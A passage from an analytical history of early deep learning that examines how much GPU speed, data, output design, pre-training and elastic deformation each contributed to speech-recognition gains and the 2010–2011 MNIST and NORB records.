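The next test used real queries from Microsoft's Bing mobile voice search, with up to 48 hours of training speech. In *Context-Dependent Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Deng, Acero and colleagues gave a pre-trained deep network a more detailed set of outputs. A phone sounds different depending on its neighbours, so commercial recognisers gave each phone separate states for each pair of neighbours, called triphone states. They merged the states that sounded alike into senones, and a large system has thousands of these. The voice-search network predicted senones directly, whereas the TIMIT networks had only 183 outputs, three for each of 61 phones.

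The network cut the share of sentences with at least one error by 5.8 percentage points compared with a strong GMM system, a relative reduction of 16.0%, which implies a fall from about 36% to 30%. The strong GMM system used a better training method, which adjusts the bell curves to separate right answers from wrong ones. That change within the old approach had already cut the error rate by over three points, from about 40%.

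In *Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Chen, Eversole and colleagues at Microsoft (2012) called the choice of outputs "a critical factor" in the unusual gains. Earlier systems had often split the prediction among several smaller networks. Predicting senones directly was a design idea, but it took a lot of computation. In a typical Microsoft network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and 9,304 senones, the output layer alone has 19 million of the 45 million weights. Faster hardware made this design much more practical, so its benefit came partly from computing power and partly from the idea.

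### Telephone conversations

The strongest result of the period came from telephone conversations between strangers, which are harder to transcribe than read sentences or short queries. Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) trained networks with up to nine hidden layers and more than 9,000 senones on about 300 hours of speech. The word error rate on a set of calls from 2003 fell by about a third, from 27.4% with a GMM system to 18.5%. The GMM system already used discriminative training, a kind of training that had also helped GMMs on voice search.

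A year later, Chen and colleagues from the same laboratory published training times alongside error rates. All the networks in the table have seven hidden layers, and the times are for back-propagation on a single GPU, an NVIDIA Tesla S2070. The group used the 2000 test set during development, so the 2003 set is the better measure of accuracy.

| System | Hours of speech | Training days | Word error, 2000 test | Word error, 2003 test |
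|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 309 | – | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network, 9,304 outputs | 309 | 5.4 | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Network, 32,000 outputs | 309 | 11.5 | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| Same, with labels realigned by a network | 309 | 19.8 | 15.8% | 18.9% |
| GMM, best version | 2,000 | – | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| Network, 32,000 outputs | 2,000 | 39.1 | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Same, 3,072 units per layer | 2,000 | 58.8 | 14.4% | 15.6% |

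Two pairs of rows come close to testing the scaling claim, because the network grows while the speech stays the same. Raising the number of outputs from 9,304 to 32,000 doubled the training time and lowered the error on the 2003 test by 0.3 points. Widening the hidden layers from 2,048 to 3,072 units increased the training time by 50% and lowered the error by 0.4 points. The scaling claim holds over this range, but the gains are small compared with the 7.6-point gap between the first network and the GMM.

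Increasing the training speech from 309 to 2,000 hours helped more, lowering the network's error by 3.5 points, or 2.9 if the comparison starts from the network with realigned labels. The extra speech also more than tripled the training time, so a researcher without the hardware could not have made full use of it. Raina and colleagues had described the same link between data and computation in language processing. Larger collections did not let GMMs catch up, however. In *Application Of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks To Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Jaitly and Nguyen (2012) used 5,870 hours of voice-search speech at Google, and a deep network still beat their best GMM system.

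The first network in the table, trained on 309 hours, made fewer errors than the best GMM system trained on 2,000 hours. A shortage of recorded speech therefore cannot explain why earlier recognisers had done no better than the GMM.

### Whether the comparison with GMMs was fair

Chen and colleagues replaced the GMMs with a network and left everything else in the recogniser unchanged, including the features, the training speech and the language model, which estimates how likely each sequence of words is. They had chosen the number of senones to suit the GMM. This comparison is much better than one between published records from different laboratories. It holds the data fixed, but the model, training method and amount of computation all change together.

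One way to separate them is to ask whether GMMs would have improved with as much computation as the networks received. GMM training was not short of computation, because it processes each recording independently and merges the results at the end. Chen and colleagues noted that it could run on hundreds or even thousands of servers. They had also tuned the number of senones and bell curves for accuracy, though with a simpler training method than the final system used. The best setting for 309 hours of speech was 9,304 senones with 40 bell curves each. If each curve has the usual separate mean and variance for each of its 39 inputs, the GMM has about 29 million means and variances, compared with 45 million weights in the network.

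The two models were therefore similar in size, and making the GMM larger had apparently stopped helping. The network did far more arithmetic per frame, because every frame passes through every weight and can change it, whereas a frame affects only a few of the GMM's bell curves. Extra computation helped in a model that could use it. This supports the bottleneck claim only if the deep network counts as an existing method that had been held back by slow machines. The evidence on pre-training is directly relevant to that question.

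### Pre-training mattered less with more speech

In *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling* (2012), the Toronto researchers Mohamed, Hinton and Penn still gave pre-training as one of three reasons why DBNs were competitive with GMMs, along with fine-tuning and many hidden layers. The voice-search researchers were more cautious, calling pre-training "often helpful".

By 2013, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury had concluded that pre-training was unnecessary with a very large amount of labelled speech. In that case, it mainly gave the initial weights roughly the right scale, and researchers had found simpler ways to do this. The difference in data size between TIMIT and the telephone task makes this plausible. TIMIT's training set has about 1.1 million frames, and a network with five layers of 2,048 units has about 18 million weights. The 309-hour telephone collection has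 111 million frames for 45 million weights. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so these counts overstate the independent evidence, but the contrast is still large.

Support for the sufficiency claim therefore differs between the two tasks. On TIMIT, extra layers did not help without a training method from the 2000s. On telephone speech, ordinary back-propagation could do most of the training once researchers had plenty of labelled data, fast hardware and suitable initial weights. But the telephone-speech method also predicted senones directly and scaled the initial weights carefully, so the result does not show that an unmodified network from the early 1990s needed only a faster machine.

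### Could the researchers have used CPUs?

Mohamed and colleagues reported that one GPU trained their networks 20 times faster than one core of a 2.66 GHz Intel Xeon. This ratio is more credible than the 72.6-fold speed-up for the Stanford DBN, because the CPU program seems to have been reasonably efficient. An epoch of fine-tuning took 11 minutes on the GPU. At six operations per weight per frame (two each for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight changes), the GPU did about 180 billion operations a second and the CPU core about 9 billion, or around 40% of the core's likely peak. Four such cores sharing the work perfectly would have reduced the GPU's advantage to fivefold.

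Most of the computation on TIMIT went into pre-training. This took 225 epochs for the first layer and 75 for each later one, and an epoch for the top layer of a five-layer network took about six minutes. Pre-training the whole network therefore took at most 53 hours on one GPU, while even 50 epochs of fine-tuning would have added only nine. At a fifth of the speed, a four-core CPU would have needed about eleven days for pre-training, which is slow but possible for a single network.

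In *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (2011), Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao of Google made a speech network run about ten times faster on a CPU with no loss of accuracy. A basic program took 3.89 seconds to process one second of speech, and their best version took 0.36 seconds, or about 0.21 if it skipped outputs that the recogniser did not need. This made it possible to transcribe speech in real time without special hardware such as a GPU.

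However, these measurements are all for running a trained network. Vanhoucke and colleagues wrote that the techniques "extend readily to neural network training", but they did not test this, and there is reason to doubt that the largest gains would carry over. Rearranging the calculation and using the CPU's instructions for handling four numbers at once reduced the time to 1.36 seconds, and both would help training. The next large improvement came from storing most weights as 8-bit integers, but Steinkraus and colleagues had found even 24 bits too few for training. Skipping outputs would not carry over directly to training either, because standard training compares the probabilities of all the states.

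The same experiments show why GPUs suit training so well. When frames arrived one at a time, the GPU took 0.49 seconds and the best CPU program took 0.47. In batches of 128, the GPU took 0.02 seconds. Training can always use large batches because it works from stored recordings, while live transcription cannot wait for them to fill. Assuming two operations per weight per frame, the GPU performed about 290 billion operations a second on the batches of 128. The fastest matrix library that Vanhoucke and colleagues tried on the CPU managed about 15 billion on a batch of 16. The ratio is close to 20, which agrees with the Toronto figure.

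Large batches did not cancel out this advantage. Chen and colleagues found that batches of up to about 1,000 frames caused little loss of accuracy, except early in training, when smaller batches were safer. They also found that single-frame batches did not harm accuracy, so they used larger ones only to make efficient use of the GPU.

Training on CPUs was much less practical for telephone speech. Based on Chen and colleagues' figures, their GPU did about 500 billion operations a second, roughly five times what Lee and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication on a well-tuned four-core CPU. The network that took 5.4 days to train would have taken about four weeks on such a CPU, and the one that took 59 days would have taken most of a year. Spreading the work over many servers was difficult because, with 100 million weights, each server would have had to send and receive 800 megabytes per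 batch.

Google got around this with DistBelief, which trained networks on a large cluster of ordinary machines. According to Deng and colleagues, copies of the network worked on different parts of the data and sent their changes to a central server without waiting for one another. Each copy therefore used slightly outdated weights, but training still worked despite the resulting errors. A company with a large cluster and the engineers to program it did not strictly need GPUs, but GPUs made the same kind of training possible for a university group.

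The researchers relied on speed more than the time saved on a single training run suggests. The Toronto group tested networks with up to eight layers and several widths, input windows and kinds of features, and a fivefold slowdown would have applied to all of that work. Deng and colleagues recalled that even with GPUs, training was too slow for the experiments needed to establish which parts of the original recipe mattered.

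## A plain network sets the handwritten-digit record

In March 2010, Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, trained ordinary multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) to recognize handwritten digits, using a graphics card and standard back-propagation. Their experiment was simpler than the speech work, which had combined new hardware with large collections of recordings, a new set of outputs and, at first, pre-training. Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, an error rate of 0.35%, which was lower than any working system had achieved before. They took this as evidence that hardware had been the main obstacle.

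### The digits and the training method

US Census Bureau employees wrote half of the MNIST digits, and high-school students, whose writing is harder to read, wrote the other half. The original collection used one group for training and the other for testing. LeCun and Cortes explain in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits* that they mixed the two groups and made sure no writer appeared in both the training and test sets. They also scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in an image of 28 by 28. Scaling and centring help an MLP a great deal, because it has to learn a shifted digit as if it were a new shape.

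Cireşan and colleagues enlarged the images to 29 by 29 pixels, which gave 841 inputs, and rescaled the grey levels to run from −1 to 1. They trained five networks with between two and nine hidden layers. Each unit passed its weighted sum a through the curve

y(a) = 1.7159 tanh(0.6666 a)

The activation function is an S-shaped curve like the logistic function, but centred on zero and steeper in the middle. The weights started as random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. Training was online, with a step size that shrank by a constant factor after each epoch, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. There was no pre-training, and the units did not share weights as they do in a convolutional network.

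Researchers usually hold back some training images for validation, to decide which version of a network to keep. Cireşan and colleagues trained only on deformed digits, so they validated on all 60,000 originals. This is a weaker check than using held-back images, because the network had seen distorted copies of the same digits. But it seems to have done little harm, since the versions they chose made between one and six more test errors than the best version of the same network at any point in training.

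Online training is poorly suited to graphics cards, so Cireşan and colleagues wrote their own routines for it. These cut the weight matrix into strips, gave each strip to a different group of threads, and added up the partial sums. The program updated up to 5 billion weights a second. At six operations per update, the same count used for the speech networks, that is 30 billion operations a second, about twenty times the speed of Steinkraus and colleagues' online training on a 2005 card.

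### How to deform a digit

At the beginning of every epoch, the program made a new distorted copy of each training digit. The most important kind of distortion was the elastic deformation that Simard and colleagues had introduced in 2003. It works as follows:

1. For each pixel, draw two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for a horizontal displacement and one for a vertical displacement.
2. Smooth both grids of numbers by replacing each number with a weighted average of its neighbours. The averaging weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels. Cireşan and colleagues averaged over squares of 21 by 21.
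3. Multiply all the displacements by a constant α, which sets the strength of the deformation.
4. For each pixel of the new image, look up the grey level of the old image at the displaced position. Any position outside the old image counts as background.

The displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. In Simard and colleagues' example, the pixel at (0, 0) takes its new grey level from a point 1.75 pixels to the right and 0.5 down. The four pixels around that point have grey levels of 3 and 7 in the upper row and 5 and 9 in the lower row. Three quarters of the way along, the upper row gives 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 and the lower row gives 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8. The point is halfway between the rows, so the new grey level is 7.

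The result depends heavily on σ, which sets the amount of smoothing. When σ is very small, neighbouring pixels move in unrelated directions and the digit turns into noise, while a very large σ moves all the pixels together and only shifts the digit. Simard and colleagues got their best results with σ = 4 and α = 34, and Cireşan and colleagues used σ between 5 and 6 and α between 36 and 38. At these settings, a typical pixel moves about one pixel along each axis.

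Cireşan and colleagues also randomly stretched or squeezed each digit by up to 15 to 20% in width and height, and rotated or slanted it by up to 15 degrees. They reduced the limit to 7.5 degrees for 1s and 7s, because a tilted 1 can look like a 7. These choices put a good deal of human knowledge about handwriting into the training data, though the network had no built-in knowledge of images.

### Results and running times

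The last column of the table is calculated from the 40-fold speed-up that Cireşan and colleagues reported for training on their GTX 280 compared with their CPU.

| Units in the hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Test error | Lowest test error during training | GPU hours | Implied CPU days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 0.44% | 23.4 | 39 |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 0.40% | 44.2 | 74 |
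| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 0.39% | 66.7 | 111 |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 0.32% | 114.5 | 191 |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 0.44% | 0.43% | 107.7 | 180 |

The best network would have taken about 190 days to train on the CPU. Most of the training removed only the last few errors, since the networks got below 1% error after 20 to 30 epochs, which took less than two hours on the GPU.

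A well-written CPU program would probably have taken less than 190 days. At a fortieth of the GPU's best speed, the CPU did about 0.75 billion operations a second, while the Toronto speech group got about 9 billion from one core with the same clock speed. Part of that gap comes from the training method, because the Toronto program used mini-batches, which need far less memory traffic. But the CPU program looks slow even for online training. Each weight change reads three four-byte numbers and writes one, which moves 16 bytes. That comes to 80 gigabytes a second on the GPU and 2 on the CPU, yet the GTX 280's memory was only about 13 times faster than that of an Intel chip similar to the CPU. If memory speed was the limit on both machines, careful programming would have cut the 190 days to about two months.

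### The argument for hardware

Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 each decade, and they thought this growth might matter more than better algorithms. They had beaten systems with specialised designs, pre-training and combinations of several classifiers, using a method that other researchers had set aside. They also pointed out that the MLPs in the first MNIST experiments were small, apparently because researchers could not train larger ones on CPU cores at least 20 times slower than those of 2010.

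The older records give this argument some support. LeCun and Cortes list a 1998 MLP with 1,000 hidden units that misread 4.5% of the test digits when trained without distorted images. In 2003, Simard and colleagues' smaller MLP, with 800 hidden units and also trained without distortions, misread 1.6%, about a third as many. Simard and colleagues understated this progress by giving the 1998 network's error rate with distortions as 1.6%. LeCun and Cortes list 3.8% for that network with distortions, and their 1.6% entry is for a smaller network and digits that a program had first straightened.

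Simard and colleagues gave faster hardware and a new error function as possible explanations. In their tests with elastic deformations, the new error function made only a modest difference, lowering the error rate from 0.9% to 0.7%. Training time could therefore explain much of the result, but other settings matter too. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) trained MLPs with one hidden layer on the undistorted digits and could reach 1.6% only with mini-batches of five examples or fewer.

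The nine-layer network is the most striking evidence from 2010 because many researchers then believed that back-propagation alone could not train such a network. *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (Manzagol, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) said that attempts to train deep networks had been unsuccessful until pre-training arrived. A month before the MLP result, *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) still credited the best deep-network results to methods that included unsupervised learning. Cireşan and colleagues' network had nine hidden layers, started from random weights and misread only 0.44% of the digits. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the four researchers, later told Serious Science that GPUs had become fast enough to train networks that "seemed untrainable before", and that a reviewer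 had called the result a wake-up call.

It is less clear that speed made the nine layers trainable. The gradient vanishes when the error signal shrinks from layer to layer, and at the start of training this shrinkage depends on the initial weights and the activation curve. Weights spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 have a standard deviation of 0.029. Each unit receives error signals from 1,000 units above it, with random signs, so their weighted sum is about √1,000 × 0.029 ≈ 0.91 times as large as a typical signal. The slope of the curve at its centre is 1.7159 × 0.6666 ≈ 1.14, and 0.91 × 1.14 ≈ 1.04. The error signal therefore stays roughly the same size from layer to layer, or shrinks slightly where units are away from the centre of the curve. With a logistic curve and the same weights, the factor would be at most 0.23 per layer, and less than a hundred-thousandth of the signal would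 remain after eight layers.

This rough calculation covers only the start of training, but it suggests that the network's settings let it avoid the worst of the problem. Cireşan and colleagues took the curve from a 1998 paper by LeCun and others, so these settings did not need a GPU or any recent discovery. That supports the sufficiency claim in one respect, but someone with the same GPU and a poor choice of curve might have failed. Speech researchers later came to a similar view of what pre-training had contributed on large datasets.

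The nine-layer network made 44 errors, compared with 41 for the network with four hidden layers, which had a quarter fewer weights and took less time to train. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that performance "clearly profits" from more layers and more units, but in their first four networks both increased together. Only the nine-layer network separates the two, and its result suggests that depth beyond four or five layers did not help with this task.

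### A record by four digits

Before 2010, the best published results on MNIST came from convolutional networks. Simard and colleagues' network had an error rate of 0.40% in 2003. In 2006, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues trained a larger convolutional network with about 550,000 elastic distortions of the training digits, and reported the results in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*. The network's error rate was 0.49% when all its weights started at random and 0.39% when unsupervised learning had set the first layer. They called 0.39% the best anyone had reported, but added that it was not statistically different from 0.40%.

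Cireşan and colleagues were less cautious and called 0.35% "significantly better" than both, though the differences are only four and five digits in 10,000. On a different 10,000 digits from the same kinds of writers, the count of 35 errors would have varied by about √35 ≈ 6 either way from sampling alone.

A fairer test uses the fact that both systems read the same digits. Yadav and Bottou explain the method. Digits that both systems misread, or that both read correctly, say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. Let n₁₂ be the number of digits that only the older system misreads, and n₂₁ the number that only the newer one misreads. The newer system is better with 95% confidence if

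n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

For 39 errors compared with 35, the left-hand side is 4, so the condition holds only if n₁₂ = 4 and n₂₁ = 0. The MLP would have to read correctly every digit that Ranzato and colleagues' network got right. Even then, its advantage would be doubtful, because if the two systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all four would favor the MLP one time in 16, or about 6% of the time.

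Real systems disagree much more than that. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, listed every error that four leading systems made on the test digits. One of the four, Simard and colleagues' convolutional network, made 42 errors, so its true error rate was 0.42%. The other three made 54, 56 and 63. According to the lists, the convolutional network shared only 17 to 20 of its errors with each of the others.

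Suppose the MLP and Ranzato and colleagues' network shared 20 errors. Then n₁₂ is 19 and n₂₁ is 15, and two equally good systems would produce a gap at least this large in the MLP's favour about 30% of the time. For Simard and colleagues' 42 errors, the same assumption gives about 16%. Two networks that both learned from elastic deformations may well share more than 20 errors, but to reach 95% confidence against the 42 errors, the MLP would have had to share at least 31 of its 35. The test also assumes that the digits are independent. Yadav and Bottou traced almost half the test digits to just 48 writers, so this is not quite true. A system that has trouble with one writer may make several errors at once, so chance differences are probably larger than the formula allows.

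Training adds its own randomness. In 2011 the same researchers trained seven smaller MLPs in the same way from different random weights, and these made between 62 and 72 errors each. The standard deviation was about four errors, as large as the record's margin. The record is also the best result from five networks, which biases it slightly in the method's favour.

Keysers had already calculated in 2006 that a majority vote of the four systems, with the convolutional network deciding ties, would make 35 errors, a rate of 0.35%. Nobody had built this combined system, and Keysers chose its members after their results were known. Still, the result suggests that CPU-based methods could have matched the GPU record if somebody had combined them. Keysers warned that further improvements on MNIST might be largely due to chance and to researchers adapting their methods to the test set.

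Yadav and Bottou checked the second of these worries. MNIST's creators had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the rest had disappeared. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the original collection and tested several kinds of system on them. An MLP with 800 hidden units misclassified 1.61% of the usual test set and 2.02% of the new digits, while the error rates of two modern convolutional networks rose from about 0.4% to about 0.5%. The systems' ranking hardly changed. The true error rate of the 2010 network is therefore probably higher than 0.35%, but large differences between systems on MNIST are likely to be real.

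So the record shows that a plain MLP had caught up with the best convolutional networks, but not that it had overtaken them. Catching up was still surprising. In 2003 the best MLP with elastic deformations had made about 70 errors, and halving that number is far too large an improvement to be due to chance.

### How much came from deformation, size and averaging

The first four networks in the table come closest to testing the scaling claim. Increasing the number of weights ninefold, from 1.34 to 12.11 million, cut the errors from 49 to 35 and made training take five times as long. If the two networks shared 20 errors, a drop this large would occur by chance only about 2 to 3% of the time. It is also larger than the usual variation between training runs. The errors fell at every step, by three, five and six, so there was no sign of a plateau at the largest size. The scaling claim holds here,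 though the gain is small compared with the effect of deformation.

Cireşan and colleagues trained all five networks with deformation, so the 2010 results do not measure how much deformation helped. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) provided most of the missing evidence in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*. They trained committees of seven MLPs, each with a single hidden layer of 800 units, and changed only how they prepared the images. In some experiments they also stretched or squeezed every digit except 1 to a width of 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20 pixels, using a different width for each of six networks, and trained the seventh on the original widths. The means in the table are calculated from the individual results.

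| Networks | Training images | Individual errors | Mean | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 units | Original | 1.72–1.91% | 1.80% | 1.70% |
| 800 units | Varied widths | 1.37–1.79% | 1.55% | 1.31% |
| 800 units | Deformed | 0.62–0.72% | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| 800 units | Deformed, with different settings for each network | 0.55–0.94% | 0.74% | 0.49% |
| 800 units | Varied widths and deformed | 0.59–0.78% | 0.67% | 0.43% |
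| Five hidden layers, 12.11 million weights | Varied widths and deformed | 0.35–0.52% | 0.43% | 0.31% |

Deformation alone reduced the average error of the small networks from 1.80% to 0.69%, or 111 fewer errors in 10,000. Replacing a small network with the large one, on deformed digits of the original width, removed another 34 errors, bringing the rate to 0.35%. The committee of large networks removed four more. By this count, deformation accounted for about three quarters of the improvement from 1.80% to 0.31%.

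The shares look different as proportions. Deformation cut the errors by 62%, and the larger network then cut the remaining errors by 49%, or 38% using the average of the seven large networks. Proportions are arguably the better measure, because the last errors on MNIST are the hardest to remove. Many of the remaining digits are ambiguous even to people, and the 2010 network ranked the correct digit second in 30 of its 35 errors.

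The calculation adds deformation first and size second, and the reverse order would probably attribute almost none of the improvement to size. Yadav and Bottou trained MLPs with between 300 and 1,100 hidden units on undeformed digits and found no statistically significant differences between them. Cireşan and colleagues reported that their large networks would overfit without deformation. The extra weights were therefore useful only once the training images were varied enough.

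Averaging did surprisingly well for the amount of computation it took. A committee of seven networks, each with a single hidden layer of 800 units, had about 4.8 million weights in total and made 43 errors, the same as the average large network with 12.11 million weights. The gain depended on the members being different. A committee whose members differed only in their random starting weights, trained without deformation, made just ten fewer errors than its average member. Varying the widths of the digits helped because people write them in different proportions, and Cireşan and colleagues chose that variation by looking at handwriting.

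The 0.31% committee is also a more convincing record than the single network. It made 11 fewer errors than the 42 made by Simard and colleagues' network, and if the two shared about 18 errors, the difference just passes the 95% test. The committee took a lot of computing, because the researchers had to train six more large networks. They used a newer card, a GTX 480, and reported that it was 50 times faster than their CPU.

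Comparisons between records can also mix the effect of the training method with that of the data. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), Schmidhuber described the 0.35% error rate, which he credited to back-propagation on GPUs with distorted training images, as three times better than the 1.2% of an earlier pre-trained network. But the earlier network was trained only on the original digits, where it did better than plain MLPs, which had error rates of 1.5% or more.

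### Endless examples and the machine to use them

Someone who credits hardware can accept all these figures and still object to counting deformation as a separate cause. Training on a fixed set of 60,000 digits stops being useful once the network has learned them, as one of LeCun's convolutional networks had, with a training error of 0.01%. Deformation removes that limit by supplying new examples, but the network has to process each one. Cireşan and colleagues reported a top speed of 5 billion weight changes a second and a total of more than 10¹⁵ per network. For the largest network, these figures imply between about 1,400 and 2,800 epochs, or some 80 to 170 million different digits. On this view, deformation was a way of using computing power to get more training data, and a researcher with a slow machine could have known the method but been unable to do the training it required.

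The running times support part of this. Training on the deformed images took much longer than making them. The CPU could distort the whole training set in 93 seconds, and a GPU routine for the smoothing step cut this to nine. At the speed of the 2010 CPU program, one epoch for the largest network would have taken about an hour and a half.

In a small modern rerun, the network also benefited from longer training when its training digits were deformed. cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp* trained an MLP with two hidden layers and 536,000 weights for 15 epochs in about 80 seconds on a laptop's CPU. Without deformation, the test error levelled off at 2.0 to 2.2%. With deformation, it reached 1.17% and was still trending down at the end. The exact numbers mean little, because this was a single run with milder deformation and a slightly different training rule.

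Most of the gain from deformation did not need a GPU, which weakens this argument. In 2003, Simard and colleagues had trained an MLP with 800 hidden units to an error rate of 0.7% on the CPUs of the time. The seven networks of the same size in 2011 averaged 0.69%, so eight years of faster hardware had made no visible difference to a network of that size trained in that way. Faster hardware can therefore explain the step from 0.69% to 0.35%, where the networks were much larger, but not the much bigger step from 1.80% to 0.69%. That bigger step depended at least partly on an idea missing in the 1990s, a better way to deform the images, since Simard and colleagues' MLP had reached only 1.1% with ordinary shifts, rotations and similar distortions.

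Design could also replace much of the computation. Simard and colleagues' convolutional network, trained on a 2003 CPU, made only seven more errors than the best MLP of 2010, which was trained on a graphics card. It had roughly 130,000 weights, about a ninetieth as many as the MLP. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported that convolutional networks on GPUs also reached 0.35% error. For MNIST, then, the general claim that computing power had held neural networks back is hard to defend. Lack of computation held back large plain MLPs, but a convolutional network had already achieved an error rate below 0.5% without a GPU.

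The result is also largely compatible with the argument Geman and colleagues made in 1992, that a flexible network would need either a prohibitive number of examples or assumptions built in by its designer. The MLP of 2010 had tens of millions of examples, and the rules for making them contained the assumptions. Geman and colleagues did not foresee that designers could put their knowledge into the training data and use a fast machine to train a plain network on it.

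That approach depends on knowing which changes leave an image's meaning intact. *Experience in Training (Deep) Multi-Layer Perceptrons to Classify Digits* (2012), an account of early attempts to use the method, identifies this as the method's main drawback, since suitable transformations may be known for handwritten digits but not in general. A digit remains the same digit when its strokes wobble slightly. In photographs of objects, the viewpoint, lighting and background can all change. Two-dimensional deformations cover much less of this variation, and a plain MLP has no other protection against it.

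## Convolutional networks on GPUs: digits, toys and small photographs

A convolutional network is better suited to photographs than a plain MLP because it detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image. In January 2011, ten months after the MLP record, Cireşan and colleagues reported convolutional networks trained on graphics cards that matched that record on digits and set new records on images of toys and small colour photographs. They repeated many of the experiments starting from different random weights, which makes it easier than usual to tell what lowered the error rates.

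### Convolution, pooling and adaptable code

Each filter in a convolutional layer is a small grid of weights. The network slides it across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, which gives a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. If the image is M pixels wide, the filter is K pixels wide and the network skips S pixels between positions, the map has a width of

(M − K) / (S + 1) + 1

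For example, a filter 5 pixels wide that skips every other position turns an image 29 pixels wide into a map (29 − 5)/2 + 1 = 13 pixels wide. A layer produces many such maps, and each filter in the next layer takes several of them as input.

Max-pooling then divides each map into small squares and keeps only the largest value in each. Squares of 2 by 2 halve the map's width, and a pattern can move slightly within a square without changing the output. LeCun's 1998 network shrank its maps differently, and Simard and colleagues skipped pixels. Cireşan and colleagues cite experiments by Scherer, Müller and Behnke (2010) in which max-pooling could speed up training and improve generalisation. If that is right, the 2011 networks had a useful part that these earlier designs lacked, which counts against the sufficiency claim.

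The top layers are fully connected, as in an MLP. The researchers trained all the weights with online back-propagation, again without pre-training. They used the same activation function and range of starting weights as for the 2010 MLP.

According to Cireşan and colleagues, earlier GPU programs for convolutional networks were hard-coded to suit the hardware. Theirs let them choose the image size, the number of layers and maps, the filter sizes and the connections between maps. The newer GTX 480 made this easier because it had a cache for its main memory, so fairly simple code ran fast. The program ran two to three times faster on it than on a GTX 285. Large networks now took days to train instead of months, and the group could try many designs.

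They reported an overall speed-up of 10 to 60 times over a compiler-optimised CPU program. One epoch of their toy-recognition network took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on the CPU. The layer sizes imply at most about 260 trillion operations per epoch, including the checks on training and test images. The CPU therefore did about 2 billion operations a second, less than a quarter of what the Toronto speech group got from one core. So part of the 60-fold ratio reflects a slow CPU program, as with the earlier speed-ups.

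### Digits: the same accuracy with far fewer weights

Cireşan and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on deformed MNIST digits. The smallest, with two convolutional layers of 20 and 60 maps, misclassified 1.02% of the test digits. Adding a fully connected layer of 150 units reduced the error to 0.55%, and a third convolutional layer reduced it to 0.38%. A network with six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer reached 0.35%, the same as the best MLP.

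They concluded that additional layers give better networks, but the number of weights changed along with the depth. The last improvement was also only three digits in 10,000. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) later reported error rates from 0.40% to 0.53% for five smaller convolutional networks trained in the same way on digits of the original width. A difference of 0.03 percentage points between single runs is well within that variation. The deepest network did learn in fewer epochs, though each took longer. After 17 epochs its error was 0.48%, compared with 0.68% for the network with four hidden layers.

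The same 2012 experiments allow a fairer comparison with the MLP. The researchers trained 35 networks, each with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, on the seven versions of the digits used for their MLP committee. The layer sizes imply about 76,000 weights per network. Their average error was 0.44%, compared with 0.43% for the seven large MLPs, which had 12.11 million weights each, about 160 times as many. The difference in arithmetic was smaller, roughly sixfold per digit, because a convolutional network uses each filter weight at many positions.

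Computing power still limited the larger networks. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that connecting every map to every map in the layer below would make it impractical to train big, deep networks for hundreds of epochs, even on GPUs, so they connected each map to a random selection of those maps.

### Toys: better inputs and many repeated runs

The NORB collection contains images of 50 toys in five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Two cameras photographed each toy from many angles and under six kinds of lighting. A network trains on five toys from each category and then has to classify the other five.

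Cireşan and colleagues used one network design throughout, with 300 maps in the first convolutional layer and 500 in the second. They changed only the inputs, shifting the training images by up to 5% in some runs and adding the output of two fixed filters in others. One filter responds to spots brighter than their surroundings, and the other to darker spots.

| Training images | Fixed contrast filters | Mean test error | Standard deviation | Runs |
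|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 7.86% | 0.55 | 50 |
| Shifted | No | 4.71% | 0.57 | 50 |
| Original | Yes | 3.94% | 0.48 | 50 |
| Shifted | Yes | 2.53% | 0.40 | 100 |

The filters roughly halved the error and the shifts cut it by more than a third, whether or not the other was used. None of these gains came from a larger network. Longer training would probably not have helped either, since the networks made no mistakes on the training images after three to six epochs. Cireşan and colleagues blamed a lack of variety. The 24,300 training images show only 25 different objects, from various angles and in various lighting conditions.

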